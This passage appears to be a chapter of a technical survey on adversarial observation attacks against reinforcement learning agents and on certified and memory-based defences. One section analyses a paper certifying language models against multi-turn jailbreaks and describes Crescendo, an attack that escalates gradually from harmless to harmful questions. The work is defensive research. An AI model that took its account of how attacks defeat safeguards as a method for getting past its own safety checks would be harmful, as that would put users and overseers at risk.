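An Atari agent trained by Q-learning computes a value for each action and takes the action with the highest value. Convex relaxation gives bounds on these values over the perturbation set. Suppose the value of "up" stays between 4.1 and 4.6 on every allowed observation, and the value of "down" stays between 3.2 and 3.9. Then no allowed perturbation can stop the agent from choosing "up". If the upper bound for "down" were 4.3, the ranges would overlap and the proof would fail, even if "up" had the higher value on every allowed observation. Bounding the difference between the two values directly can still succeed, because both depend on the same observation.

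Zhang and colleagues measured in 2020 how often such proofs succeed. They trained agents to keep the preferred action ranked first on all allowed observations, in which each pixel could change by at most 1/255. One version of the training searched for the worst observation with gradient steps, and the other used convex relaxation. The table gives the natural score, the score under a ten-step gradient attack and the share of actions certified.

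| Game | Gradient search: natural / under attack | Certified | Convex relaxation: natural / under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 / 21 | 0% | 21 / 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | 33.9 / 23.7 | 0% | 30 / 30 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,245 / 1,006 | 0% | 1,235 / 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 34,032 / 20,402 | 0% | 44,638 / 44,732 | 47.5% |

A missing certificate doesn't show that an attack exists. The Pong agent trained by gradient search kept its perfect score under attack even though none of its actions were certified, probably because the relaxation is loose for networks not trained with it. On RoadRunner, the agent trained with the relaxation had certificates for less than half of its actions, but even a 50-step attack did not lower its score. Later training methods have raised that share, to about 95% for the agent that Li and colleagues trained in 2024.

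Certification can lower natural return. The fully certified Freeway agent scored 30 both with and without an attack, while an ordinary agent scored 34 without an attack and 0 under one.

For robots that choose forces from a continuous range, almost any change in the observation alters the action slightly, so one can prove at most that the action changes little. Zhang and colleagues computed upper limits on this change for five control tasks, and their smoothness penalty made the limits a few times smaller.

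### From certified actions to a certified return

If every action in a run has a certificate, an attack cannot change the run's return. In the starting state, the agent takes the same action with or without the attack, so with the same random draws the environment moves to the same next state. The same argument applies at each later state until the run ends.

Certificates cover only the runs that someone has checked, but statistics can extend the guarantee to others. All 50 test runs of the certified Pong agent scored 21 and had a certificate at every step. If the runs are independent, then with 95% confidence at least 94.2% of all runs would do the same. Even if an attack reduced every other run to the worst possible score, −21, the average would still be at least 18.6.

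A single uncertified step breaks the argument, because the adversary may be able to change that action, which leads to a different state where the certificates from the recorded run don't apply. The new branch would have to be simulated and its steps certified, and each uncertified step on it creates another split. If a run has 1,000 steps and the adversary can choose between two actions at each uncertified one, BankHeist's certification rate of 98.4% leaves about 16 such steps and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible futures, while a rate of 95% leaves about 50 steps and 10¹⁵ futures. Random events in the game multiply these numbers.

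The sweeps that compute the robust return in small SA-MDPs avoid this growth by merging all branches that reach the same state. If no reward is negative and the values start at 0, every sweep gives a valid return certificate, even before the values converge. In large tasks, two branches rarely reach exactly the same state, so few can be merged.

Assuming that all reward after the first uncertified step is lost would avoid the branching, but the guarantee would then cover only the rewards before that step. If uncertified steps occur independently at BankHeist's rate, the first one comes after about 60 steps on average. In practice they may cluster, which would make the certified stretches longer. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a certified return is impossible for most reinforcement learning tasks.

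### Adding noise to certify the return

In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) show how to certify the return without certifying any action. In both training and use, their agent adds fresh Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every number it observes before choosing an action. The certificate therefore applies to the noisy policy, not the original one.

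Their adversary differs from the usual one in an SA-MDP. It may remember the whole run and adapt to it, and it may concentrate its effort on a few critical steps. Its limit is a single budget b for the run. If δ_t is the alteration at step t and ‖δ_t‖ is its length in the L2 norm, then

√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + ⋯) ≤ b.

Suppose the agent reaches some score with probability at least p when nobody attacks. Under any such attack, it still reaches that score with probability at least

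Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − b/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x. For an agent that wins 90% of its games without an attack, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. If the adversary's budget equals the standard deviation of the noise, the certified probability of winning is Φ(0.28) = 0.61.

| b/σ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified probability of winning | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

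Smoothing was already an established defence for image classifiers. An attack on a classifier shifts the centre of the noise without changing its shape, which makes the proof fairly simple. In a run with many steps, the adversary can base later alterations on the noise in earlier observations, so the attacked observations no longer follow a shifted Gaussian. Kumar and colleagues proved that this freedom doesn't lower the guarantee. In the worst case over all environments, the adversary uses its whole budget on one number in the first observation.

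Suppose the agent wins if the first number it observes, including the noise, is below a threshold, and this happens in 90% of runs. An adversary that shifts the number up by σ reduces the share to 61%, which matches the bound, so no better bound is possible for anyone who knows only p, b and σ. Most games don't depend on a single reading, and their true robust return may be much higher than the bound.

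### From a probability to an average score

Applying the same formula to each possible score gives a bound on the average score. Suppose an agent scores 20 in 80% of runs, 10 in 15% and 0 in 5%, for an average of 17.5. It scores at least 10 with probability 0.95 and at least 20 with probability 0.80. With b = σ, the certified probabilities are 0.74 and 0.44, so the certified average is 10 × 0.74 + 10 × 0.44 = 11.8. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bounds the average directly by solving an optimisation problem.

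If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation d, the certified average is the natural average minus d·b/σ. A consistent agent therefore has a higher certified average than an erratic one with the same natural average.

Kumar and colleagues estimated the score distribution from 10,000 runs and allowed for sampling error. The inequality they used for score distributions gives a margin of 0.014 at 95% confidence. For an agent that won 9,000 of the runs, this margin lowers the certified probability of winning at b = σ from 0.61 to 0.58.

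### How the noise limits the guarantee

More noise makes b/σ smaller, but it also makes the agent play worse. Suppose doubling σ reduces the agent's natural chance of winning from 0.90 to 0.85. The certified chance then rises from 0.61 to 0.70. If the natural chance instead drops to 0.70, the certified chance falls to 0.51. The noise lowers the agent's natural return even if nobody ever attacks it.

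A total budget also translates poorly into the per-step budgets of most SA-MDP research. The Atari agents in these experiments observe images of 84 × 84 pixels. Changing every pixel by 1/255 alters the image by a Euclidean length of 84/255 = 0.33, and doing so for 100 steps uses a total budget of 3.3. To keep b/σ at 1, the agent would have to add noise with a standard deviation of 3.3 to pixels that range from 0 to 1, which would obscure the image.

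Kumar and colleagues tested the method on short tasks. Their version of Pong ended after one point, typically after about 100 steps, and they stopped Freeway after 250 steps. The other two were classic control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car up a hill. On Pong and the pole task, the certified average of the smoothed agent was higher than the average an undefended agent achieved under attack. On a full game of Pong, they found that the certificates do not scale with the length of the game.

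### A bound from the network's weights

Another way to certify the return starts from Zhang and colleagues' bound on the damage (Theorem 5), which limits the loss under attack to α times the largest change in the action distribution. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* bounds that change using the sizes of the network's weights:

natural return − robust return ≤ α · c · L̃ · ε.

The constant c depends on the type of policy. L̃ is an upper limit on how much the network can amplify a change in its input. It is the product of one number per layer, computed from the absolute values of that layer's weights and the steepest slope of its non-linear units. Pruning sets some weights to 0, which cannot increase L̃ and so cannot increase the bound.

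The theorem covers feedforward networks whose activation functions have bounded slopes, and the policy must be a Gaussian with a fixed spread or a softmax over discrete actions. It also assumes that pruning leaves the remaining weights unchanged, but in the experiments training continues between pruning steps and can make those weights larger.

A tighter bound on the loss doesn't mean the loss itself has fallen. For example, if a network has two hidden units that both compute ReLU(x) and outputs their difference, the output is always 0 and no attack can change it. Pruning one of the two output weights makes the output ReLU(x) or −ReLU(x), which an attack can change, even though L̃ falls from 2 to about 1.4. The paper's claim that pruning never makes a policy less robust is therefore false, although its theorem about the bound can still hold.

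Even when pruning does reduce the loss under attack, it can also lower the robust return. A network with every weight pruned ignores its observations, so perturbing them doesn't reduce its return, but that return may be very low. The paper accounts for this with another bound, which adds a term for the natural return lost to pruning.

The bound is also far too loose to certify anything about the robots in the experiments. For Hopper, the policy's spread is 0.1, so c is about 4. The experiments allow each of Hopper's 11 observed numbers to shift by 0.075, which gives an alteration with an L2 length, the measure used in the proof, of up to 0.25. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is then about 19,650 × L̃. No policy can lose more than 100, so the bound is informative only if L̃ is below about 0.005.

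The networks have a layer of 256 × 256 weights, and training starts from a scaled orthogonal matrix. An orthogonal matrix of this size doesn't amplify its input, but its contribution to L̃ is usually more than 10. If the weights in all three layers had equal magnitude, removing 90% of them would reduce L̃ by a factor of only about 32, which is far too little.

The constant for softmax policies is also too small. The paper gives c = 1/4, but the correct value is √2/4. With two actions, moving the network's outputs from (0, 0) to (0.1, −0.1) changes the action probabilities by 0.050, while the paper's formula allows at most 0.035. The error does not affect the argument that pruning cannot increase the bound.

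The paper's figure of up to 25% higher "certified robustness" does not refer to certificates, because the experiments measured returns under four attacks, not the bound. Pruning the smallest 30% of the weights left Hopper's natural return unchanged and raised its average return under attack by 26%. But with one method, pruning lowered both returns by 10% on Walker2d, even at the best pruning level.

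Choosing the best pruning level after seeing the results also favours pruning, because the highest of several noisy averages tends to be an overestimate. The paper reports the worst of the five training runs to rule out lucky results, but in 7 of 12 combinations of robot and pruning method, that run did worse under attack than the unpruned baseline. None of the four attacks was a trained adversary such as SA-RL or PA-AD, so the attack error could be large.

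### Bracketing one policy

A policy's robust return lies between its certified return and the lowest return under any attack tried. If an agent has a certified return of 60 and a return of 75 under the strongest attack found, its robust return is between 60 and 75. Better attacks and better proofs can narrow this range. The certificate and the attack must apply to the same perturbation sets. For example, a certificate for a total budget of b cannot be combined with an attack that may alter the observation at every step by ε, unless the attack's total stays within b.

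The gap between certified robustness and robustness measured under attack can be hard to interpret. Kumar and colleagues attacked their smoothed agents and found them significantly more robust than the certificate guaranteed, but could not tell whether the certificate was loose or the attack was weak.

A bracket on one policy's robust return gives no information about other policies, even when its two ends meet. In the X/Y task, the policy "always B" earns exactly 4 on average whatever the adversary does, so the certificate and the strongest attack give the same value. But "always A" has a robust return of 6.67. Someone who knew only the value for "always B" could not tell whether training had found the best policy or had stopped at a poor local optimum.

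### How much better could another policy be?

Bounding a policy's optimality gap requires an upper bound on the robust return of every policy. The best natural return is such a bound, because no policy's robust return exceeds its natural return. In the X/Y task, the best natural return is 8.67, so the gap of "always B" is at most 4.67, while its true gap is 2.67.

This limit can be very loose. Suppose a dial has 100 positions and the agent earns 1 for pressing the matching one of 100 buttons. The dial then jumps to a random position. With γ = 0.9, the best natural return is 10. If the adversary may show any position, it can always show the same one, so the agent can do no better than guess, and the best robust return is 10/100 = 0.1. An agent that presses buttons at random therefore has an optimality gap of 0, but comparing its robust return with the natural optimum shows only that the gap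 is at most 9.9.

Choosing one adversary and computing the best return any policy can earn against it sometimes gives a tighter limit. No policy's robust return can exceed that number, because the policy's strongest adversary does at least as much damage as the chosen one. In the example, an adversary that always shows position 1 gives a limit of 0.1, which is exact. Even the best choice of adversary doesn't always give an exact limit. In the dial game where a wrong press ends the run, the lowest such limit is 3.64, while the best memoryless policy earns 3.33.

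The method is also hard to use in large tasks, because finding the best policy against a fixed adversary means solving a POMDP. The outer problem is NP-hard, so a fast method that gives an exact limit for every SA-MDP is unlikely to exist.

The certified Pong agent is a rare case with all three kinds of certificate. Its actions did not change in any test run, its average score under attack is at least 18.6 with 95% confidence, and no agent can score more than 21. For Freeway, the certified score is 30 and an ordinary agent scored 34, so the natural optimum does not rule out a robust policy that scores at least 4 points higher than the certified score.

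For the simulated robots, even the natural optimum is unknown. Ordinary HalfCheetah agents had natural returns of 5,048 in Li and colleagues' tests and 7,117 in Zhang and colleagues' tests, and a better agent could exceed both.

### Certifying a conversation

Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, apply the SA-MDP to language models. They study jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get a harmful answer over several turns. The state is a numerical summary of the conversation so far, and the model's reply is the action. The perturbation set contains all messages within five single-character edits of a reference message. They bound the probability that the conversation stays safe for k turns, instead of bounding the return.

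Unlike in an SA-MDP, the adversary here changes the true state, because the user's altered message becomes part of the conversation. The language model also sees the whole conversation as it is, so it doesn't face the main difficulty of an SA-MDP, which is that the agent must act the same way in different true states that look alike.

The simplest bound uses p, the lowest probability of staying safe for one more turn, over all safe conversations and all allowed messages. The probability of staying safe for k turns is then at least pᵏ. For p = 0.95, this bound is 0.60 after 10 turns and 0.36 after 20.

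Liu and colleagues try to improve on this with a property they call safety persistence. From any safe state and for any allowed message, the conversation must stay safe and keep a set share of its distance from the unsafe region, with probability at least β. They prove a bound of βᵏ, but persistence alone cannot improve on pᵏ. A conversation is at least as likely to stay safe as it is to both stay safe and keep its distance, so β cannot exceed p. They describe the bound as an improvement when β is greater than p, and their experiments report β = 0.79 and p = 0.78 for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, which is possible only because both numbers are estimates.

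They also group conversations into clusters and bound the risk of staying in a cluster separately from the risk of moving to another. In one example, each turn within a cluster is safe with probability 0.98 and each move with probability 0.7, so a conversation with 3 moves in 20 turns is safe throughout with probability at least 0.24. But the adversary writes the messages, and unless something stops it from forcing a move on every turn, the bound falls to 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008.

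A more basic problem with the reported certificates is that they rest on random samples. To estimate the safety of each cluster, Liu and colleagues tried 100 randomly edited prompts and counted the safe replies. This measures the average risk, not the worst case. A message of 70 letters has about 10¹⁴ variants with exactly five letters replaced. If a million of them produced a harmful reply, 100 random samples would almost certainly miss them. Random sampling works for Kumar and colleagues because their agent adds random noise when it is used, and their theorem converts the sampled scores into a worst-case bound. The language models in these tests add no such noise.

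Even taken at face value, the guarantees are weak. The reported bound for GPT-4o is 0.55 for 5 turns and 0.32 for 10. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, it falls from 0.36 for 5 turns to 0.02 for 20. All six models date from 2024 or earlier.

The bound also doesn't cover attacks by real users, who can rewrite a whole message instead of changing five characters, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They also tested a version of Crescendo, an attack that moves gradually from harmless questions to a harmful one, and found it encouraging that the models stayed safe more often than the bound requires. But their version follows fixed templates and doesn't adapt to the replies. GPT-4o stayed safe in 62% of ten-turn conversations under this version, whereas they cite near-perfect success rates for the original attack in fewer than ten turns.

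Their summary of the theory also goes further than the 2020 theorems. It says that optimal policies in SA-MDPs "must be history-dependent or randomized" and concludes that fixed safeguards cannot guarantee robustness. But Zhang and colleagues' Theorems 3 and 4 cover only memoryless policies and show that randomising is necessary in some SA-MDPs, not all. A fixed safeguard can also be perfectly robust, since a model that refuses every request stays safe for any number of turns, although it is useless.

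## Agents with memory, and aims other than the worst case

The policies discussed so far have no memory, except for the recurrent agents in alternating training. An agent that remembers its past actions and rewards can avoid much of the damage that false observations do to a memoryless one.

### The three-state example with memory

In the three-state example of Zhang and colleagues, the agent earns 1 for leaving S1, for staying in S2 and for staying in S3, and the adversary may show any state in place of any other. An agent that ignores its observations but remembers its rewards can start by playing A1. If it earns 1, it must be in S2 or S3, so it keeps playing A1. If it earns nothing, it must be in S1, so it plays A2 once, which earns 1 and takes it to S2, and then plays A1 forever. It misses at most the first reward, so its returns from S1, S2 and S3 are 99, 100 and 100, whatever the adversary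 does. No memoryless policy earns more than about 60.7 from S1.

Even with memory, no policy is best in every state. An agent that plays A2 once and then A1 forever earns 100 from S1, and one that always plays A1 earns 100 from S2. To match both, an agent would need to take different first actions in S1 and S2, but the adversary can show it the same first observation in both. With memory, the agent loses only one reward because of this.

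The agent must be able to see its rewards while it is in use. If it can't, the adversary can show S1 at every step, leaving the agent with only its own past actions to go on. For any sequence of actions, three runs that start in different states are in different states at every step, so A1 earns a reward in two of them and A2 in one. If the starting states are equally likely, the average return cannot exceed two thirds of 100, or 66.7, which the memoryless policy "always A1" already earns. Memory still helps if the agent knows where it started. For example, if every run starts in S1, the agent can play A2 once and A1 from then on, and earn 100 without seeing its rewards.

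Many agents cannot see their rewards once deployed. A simulator computes the reward from the true state, but a robot outside the simulator would have to estimate it from the same sensors that the adversary alters. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, let the agent see rewards only during training. The recurrent agents of Zhang and colleagues remember observations and actions, but not rewards.

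Other feedback, such as whether the run continues, can take the place of rewards. In the dial game where the dial stays still and a wrong press ends the run, the best memoryless policy earns 3.33. An agent with memory can choose at random between the two buttons that could be right given its first observation. If the run continues, the button was right, and the agent keeps pressing it. It earns 10 half the time, or 5 on average. No agent can do better against an adversary that shows the true position half the time, so it no longer matters which side commits first. An agent with memory can pick a whole plan at random and stick to it, so its return is an average of the plans' returns, while a memoryless agent has to choose at random again at every step.

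### Working out the true state

When the adversary's rule ν is fixed, the agent faces a POMDP in which ν supplies the observation probabilities (Lemma 2 of Zhang and colleagues). The best action then depends on the history, but the agent can summarise the history in a belief b, which gives the probability of each true state. After it takes action a and sees observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

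b′(s′) ∝ ν(o | s′) Σ_s p(s′ | s, a) b(s).

Zhang and colleagues tried this on their grid with a target and traps. A POMDP solver found a controller with eight memory states that earned close to the highest possible reward against the adversary that had defeated the original agent. The experiment didn't test the new controller against its own strongest adversary.

If the adversary can change its rule, the agent does not know ν(o | s′) and cannot use the formula, but it can still work out which true states are possible. Let M be the set of possible states before the agent acts. Sun and Zheng update M by collecting every state that the action could lead to from some state in M, then discarding those for which the adversary could not have shown the new observation. If the agent knows the transitions and the perturbation sets, the true state remains in M whatever strategy the adversary follows.

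Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of ten cells, and its sensor can be wrong by one cell. A reading of 5 means the robot is in cell 4, 5 or 6. It moves one cell to the right, so it is now in cell 5, 6 or 7. If the sensor shows 5 again, only cells 5 and 6 remain possible. Another step to the right puts the robot in cell 6 or 7, and a reading of 8 then rules out cell 6.

An adversary that wants to hide the robot's position should make the readings consistent with the robot's moves. If it shows 5, 6 and 7 as the robot moves right, three cells remain possible after every reading. But the adversary can't move the walls, so if the robot keeps moving right, it ends up in cell 10 wherever it started, and then it knows its position without relying on the sensor.

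### Preparing for the worst possible state

Sun and Zheng's agent takes the action with the best worst-case value over the possible states:

a = argmax_a min over s ∈ M of Q(s, a).

It uses the same rule in training, where its target for Q is the reward plus γ times the best worst-case value at the next step. Computing M exactly is impractical when states are continuous, so the paper's BP-DQN method replaces M with 30 guesses of the true state from a recurrent network trained on 30 runs with random actions and random attacks. Nothing guarantees that the true state is close to one of the guesses.

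They tested BP-DQN on a continuous 10 × 10 map. The agent earns 200 for reaching gold, loses 50 for reaching a bomb and loses 1 per step, for at most 100 steps. The table gives returns without an attack and under three attacks that could shift each coordinate by 0.5. The MinBest attack makes the agent's preferred action less likely. SA-DQN applies Zhang and colleagues' smoothness penalty to agents that learn action values.

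| Training | Natural return | Gradient attack | MinBest | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 157 | −53 | 98 | −36 |
| SA-DQN | 21 | −100 | −100 | −68 |
| BP-DQN | 163 | 176 | 114 | 177 |

The results for BP-DQN are encouraging, but each is an average over only ten episodes. SA-DQN did badly even without an attack, so we can infer little from the comparison about how robust a well-trained smooth policy would be. Both the worst-case rule and the guess of the true state seem to contribute to BP-DQN's performance. Under the gradient attack, an agent that used only the rule scored −71, and one that used only the guess scored 46. Sun and Zheng did not retrain the agents after removing a part, which may exaggerate how much each part contributes.

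For Atari games, DP-DQN uses a diffusion model to produce four cleaned versions of each frame and applies the worst-case rule to them. It needs no memory because it cleans each frame separately. On Pong, with a perturbation budget of 15/255, its lowest score under three attacks was 19.3, while SA-DQN and WocaR both fell to −21. On Freeway, it scored 28.8 without an attack, compared with 34 for an ordinary agent.

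The worst-case rule has its own weakness because it always picks a single action. In the dial game where the dial jumps after every press, an agent that chooses at random between the two possible buttons guarantees a return of 5. A deterministic agent can be safe in at most one of the three positions, so it can guarantee at most 3.33, even with memory.

### Penalising the cost of being deceived

Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, use beliefs to measure how much deception costs the agent. They compare V(s_o), the policy's return if the observation s_o is true and nobody attacks, with U(b), its return under attack when b is the belief about the true state. They split the difference into two parts. The first adds up the differences in immediate reward:

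δ(s_o, b) = R(s_o, a) − Σ_s b(s) R(s, a) + γ E[δ(s_o′, b′)].

The second part arises because the true state leads to different next states than the observed one would. It is at most γKΞ/(1 − γ), where K is the highest value of V and Ξ is the largest total variation distance between the distribution of next states the agent would expect from s_o and the distribution of the next observation it gets (Theorem 3.2). With γ = 0.99 and rewards up to 1, this bound can reach 9,900Ξ, although no return exceeds 100.

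Training maximises the natural return minus a weight λ times δ. It leaves out the second part, which Belaire and colleagues consider beyond the agent's control. This may miss losses that the agent could prevent, as with the car that can skid into a ditch. On the open road and in the bend alike, driving fast earns 3 and driving slowly earns 2, so δ is zero for every policy. The penalty therefore does not discourage the policy whose return falls from 25.3 to 5.7 under attack. All of that loss comes from the next state, and the car can prevent it by driving slowly.

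To limit computation, the main version of the method ignores the history and bases its belief on the current observation, s_o, alone. One variant, A2B, gives each nearby state s a weight of e^KL, where KL measures how differently the policy acts in s and in s_o. The other, A3B, uses a 50-step gradient search to find the most disruptive observation the adversary could have shown in s. It then gives s a weight of e^z, where z is the change in behaviour caused by s_o divided by the change caused by that worst observation. A3B therefore treats s as a less likely true state if the adversary could have shown a much more damaging observation there.

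If the search finds the true maximum, z lies between 0 and 1, so the least likely state still gets more than a third as much weight as the most likely one, and A3B rules out very little. Both variants also give the lowest weight to the possibility that the observation is unaltered, because an unaltered observation changes nothing. Yet Belaire and colleagues criticise game-theoretic methods for assuming that an adversary is always present.

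Their results are nonetheless strong. The table gives the natural return, followed by the lowest mean return under the MAD, gradient and PA-AD attacks, for five training runs per method.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4,128 / 128 | 5,002 / 427 | 5,794 / −388 | 5,620 / −121 |
| RADIAL | 3,737 / 2,288 | 5,251 / 3,480 | 4,724 / 3,441 | 5,841 / 2,567 |
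| WocaR | 3,136 / 1,510 | 4,594 / 3,895 | 5,220 / 3,475 | 5,421 / 2,779 |
| A3B | 3,766 / 2,580 | 5,341 / 4,931 | 5,538 / 4,478 | 5,580 / 3,205 |

On every robot, A3B's lowest return under the attacks tested is higher than any other method's, and its natural return is either better than that of ordinary training or within 9% of it. But these tests include neither the RS attack nor SA-RL, and the PA-AD attackers trained for only 500 episodes. RS can do far more damage than PA-AD to a robustly trained agent, so A3B's true worst-case returns could be much lower than those measured.

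### What memory costs

Zhang and colleagues note that POMDP solvers can handle only problems much smaller than those in deep reinforcement learning. Approximations can be slow to run. On Pong, Sun and Zheng's diffusion agent processed 6.6 frames per second, compared with 502 for SA-DQN, although a faster diffusion model raised the agent's speed to 93. On the map with the gold and the bomb, tracking the possible states reduced the speed from 607 to 192 steps per second and tripled the training time to about nine hours.

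Memory also makes attacks harder to evaluate. The best alteration depends on what the agent remembers as well as on the true state, so the adversary's MDP must include the agent's memory in its state. A controller with eight memory states on a grid of 100 cells gives 800 combinations, few enough for a computer to handle exactly. A recurrent network's memory is a long list of continuous numbers. An attack based only on the true state may be weaker than the strongest possible one. Sun and Zheng leave open how to design an attacker that manipulates the agent's belief, so their returns under attack may be too optimistic.

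The theory offers little to make up for this. Sun and Zheng analyse a simplified method that keeps a table of values, tracks no history and prepares for every state near the observation. Its updates need not converge. In their counterexample, two tables that differ by at most 10 differ by 11γ after one update, which is more than 10 if γ exceeds 10/11. They still prove that the attacked values end up within

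(1 + γ)/(1 − γ)² · 2εγ [l_r + l_p |S| R_max/(1 − γ)]

of the best natural values, where l_r and l_p measure how fast rewards and transition probabilities change with the state, and |S| is the number of states. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound exceeds 100 unless a shift of ε changes the reward by less than about 0.0025, even if the transitions do not depend on the state at all.

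### Is the worst case the right aim?

All these methods prepare for an adversary that does as much damage as it can. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, give two reasons why such adversaries may be rare. An attacker may have to get past well-protected sensors, which limits how often and how strongly it can interfere. The strongest attack is also difficult to compute, though this reason is weaker because attacks have improved steadily since 2017. Li and colleagues also describe strong attacks as comparatively rare in real applications.

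How rare attacks must be for ordinary training to do better on average depends on how much return robust training gives up in clean runs. Suppose the strongest known attack hits some share of runs and the rest are clean. With Li and colleagues' returns for HalfCheetah, ordinary training gives a higher average return than worst-case training unless that share exceeds 74%. When ordinary training is compared with BARPO, the threshold is only about 6%. The case against worst-case robustness is therefore much weaker when training achieves it with little loss of return in clean runs. Average return is also a poor guide when one failure can destroy the robot or injure someone.

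### Adapting to the attacker

Liu and colleagues propose that the agent should learn during use which kind of attacker it faces. Their measure is regret. Over T runs, with the adversary free to use a different rule ν_t in each one, the regret is

max over π of Σ_t [J(π, ν_t) − J(π_t, ν_t)],

where J is the average return and π_t is the policy the agent used in run t. If the regret grows more slowly than T, the agent eventually does about as well per run as the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Against a weak attacker, that policy may be far better than the most robust one.

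No algorithm can guarantee this for all policies with a bound polynomial in the size of the problem, even if the adversary has only one false observation available in each state. The proof requires false observations that stand for very different states, so small perturbations in a smooth environment may avoid the difficulty.

Their method, PROTECTED, therefore trains a small set of policies in advance and chooses only among those. After each run, it updates the probability of using each policy with EXP3, a standard algorithm for repeated choices. The probability is proportional to e raised to η times the policy's estimated total return. Since the agent sees only the return of the policy it used, EXP3 divides that return by the probability of having chosen the policy, which corrects for how rarely it tries some of them. For n policies and runs of H steps with rewards up to 1, the average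 regret is at most

2H √(n ln n / T) + gap,

where the gap is the most that any policy outside the set could gain over the best one inside it, against any attacker. With five policies, the first term is still 20% of the highest possible return after 800 runs. Reducing it to 5% takes about 13,000.

A larger set reduces the gap but slows learning. A finite set with no gap always exists, but it can be enormous. With two observations, two actions and ten steps, there are 2²⁰⁴⁶ deterministic policies with memory. Liu and colleagues therefore add policies one at a time and leave out any that are dominated, meaning some random mixture of the policies already in the set does at least as well against every attacker.

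In the example of the car that must steer towards the middle of its lane, one policy trusts the observed position and earns 10 without an attack. Another steers the opposite way and earns 10 if the adversary always swaps the two positions. Steering at random earns 5 in both cases, as does an equal mixture of the first two policies, so the random policy is dominated. An adaptive agent learns to earn close to 10 if either case lasts long enough, while the most robust memoryless policy earns 5.

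An adversary that knows the defence can remove this advantage. If it swaps the positions at random with probability ½ at every step, no policy earns more than 5. It can also wait, for example by leaving 1,000 runs clean and then always swapping in the next 1,000. An agent that trusts its observations throughout earns 10 in each of the first 1,000 runs and 0 in each of the rest. Its regret is zero, because no single policy has a higher total. Low regret therefore doesn't prevent a long series of failures, which the random policy would have avoided by earning 5 in every run.

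Belaire and colleagues object that adaptation over 800 complete runs is useless to a self-driving car that crashes in the first. Adaptation also requires the agent to see its total reward after each run. They tested PROTECTED with and without adaptation, under the same three types of attack as A3B.

| PROTECTED | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With adaptation | 3,652 / 2,221 | 6,319 / 4,720 | 7,095 / 4,411 | 5,769 / 4,228 |
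| Without adaptation | 3,573 / 2,210 | 5,019 / 3,613 | 4,777 / 2,331 | 4,620 / 3,103 |

Adaptation nearly doubled the lowest return on HalfCheetah but made almost no difference on Hopper. Belaire and colleagues write that their methods beat PROTECTED on every robot except Ant under the MAD and gradient attacks. But on Walker2d under MAD, adapting PROTECTED scored 5,148 and A3B scored 5,025. Under PA-AD, adapting PROTECTED beat A3B on every robot except HalfCheetah.

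### Perturbations linked over time

Another way to avoid excessive caution is to still train for the worst case, but limit the adversary to more realistic perturbations. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, point out that real errors usually depend on earlier ones, as when a sensor slowly drifts. Most earlier methods let the perturbation change freely from one step to the next. Their method, GRAD, treats the problem as a zero-sum game with incomplete information and trains towards an approximate equilibrium, where neither player could gain much by changing its strategy alone. They report that GRAD was more robust than earlier methods on continuous control tasks, whether or not the perturbations were linked over time.

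Memory can be far more valuable when perturbations are linked across steps. Suppose the adversary in the lane example must decide at the start of each run whether to swap the two positions for the whole run. An agent that sees its rewards can guess at the first step and learn from the result whether to trust its observations. It earns ½ on average at the first step and 9 from the remaining steps, for a total of 9.5 instead of 5.

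The designer has to be sure that the limit holds. Natural drift may stay within it, but an attacker who controls the sensor's output can swap the positions at random at every step, and the agent's best possible return is then 5 again.
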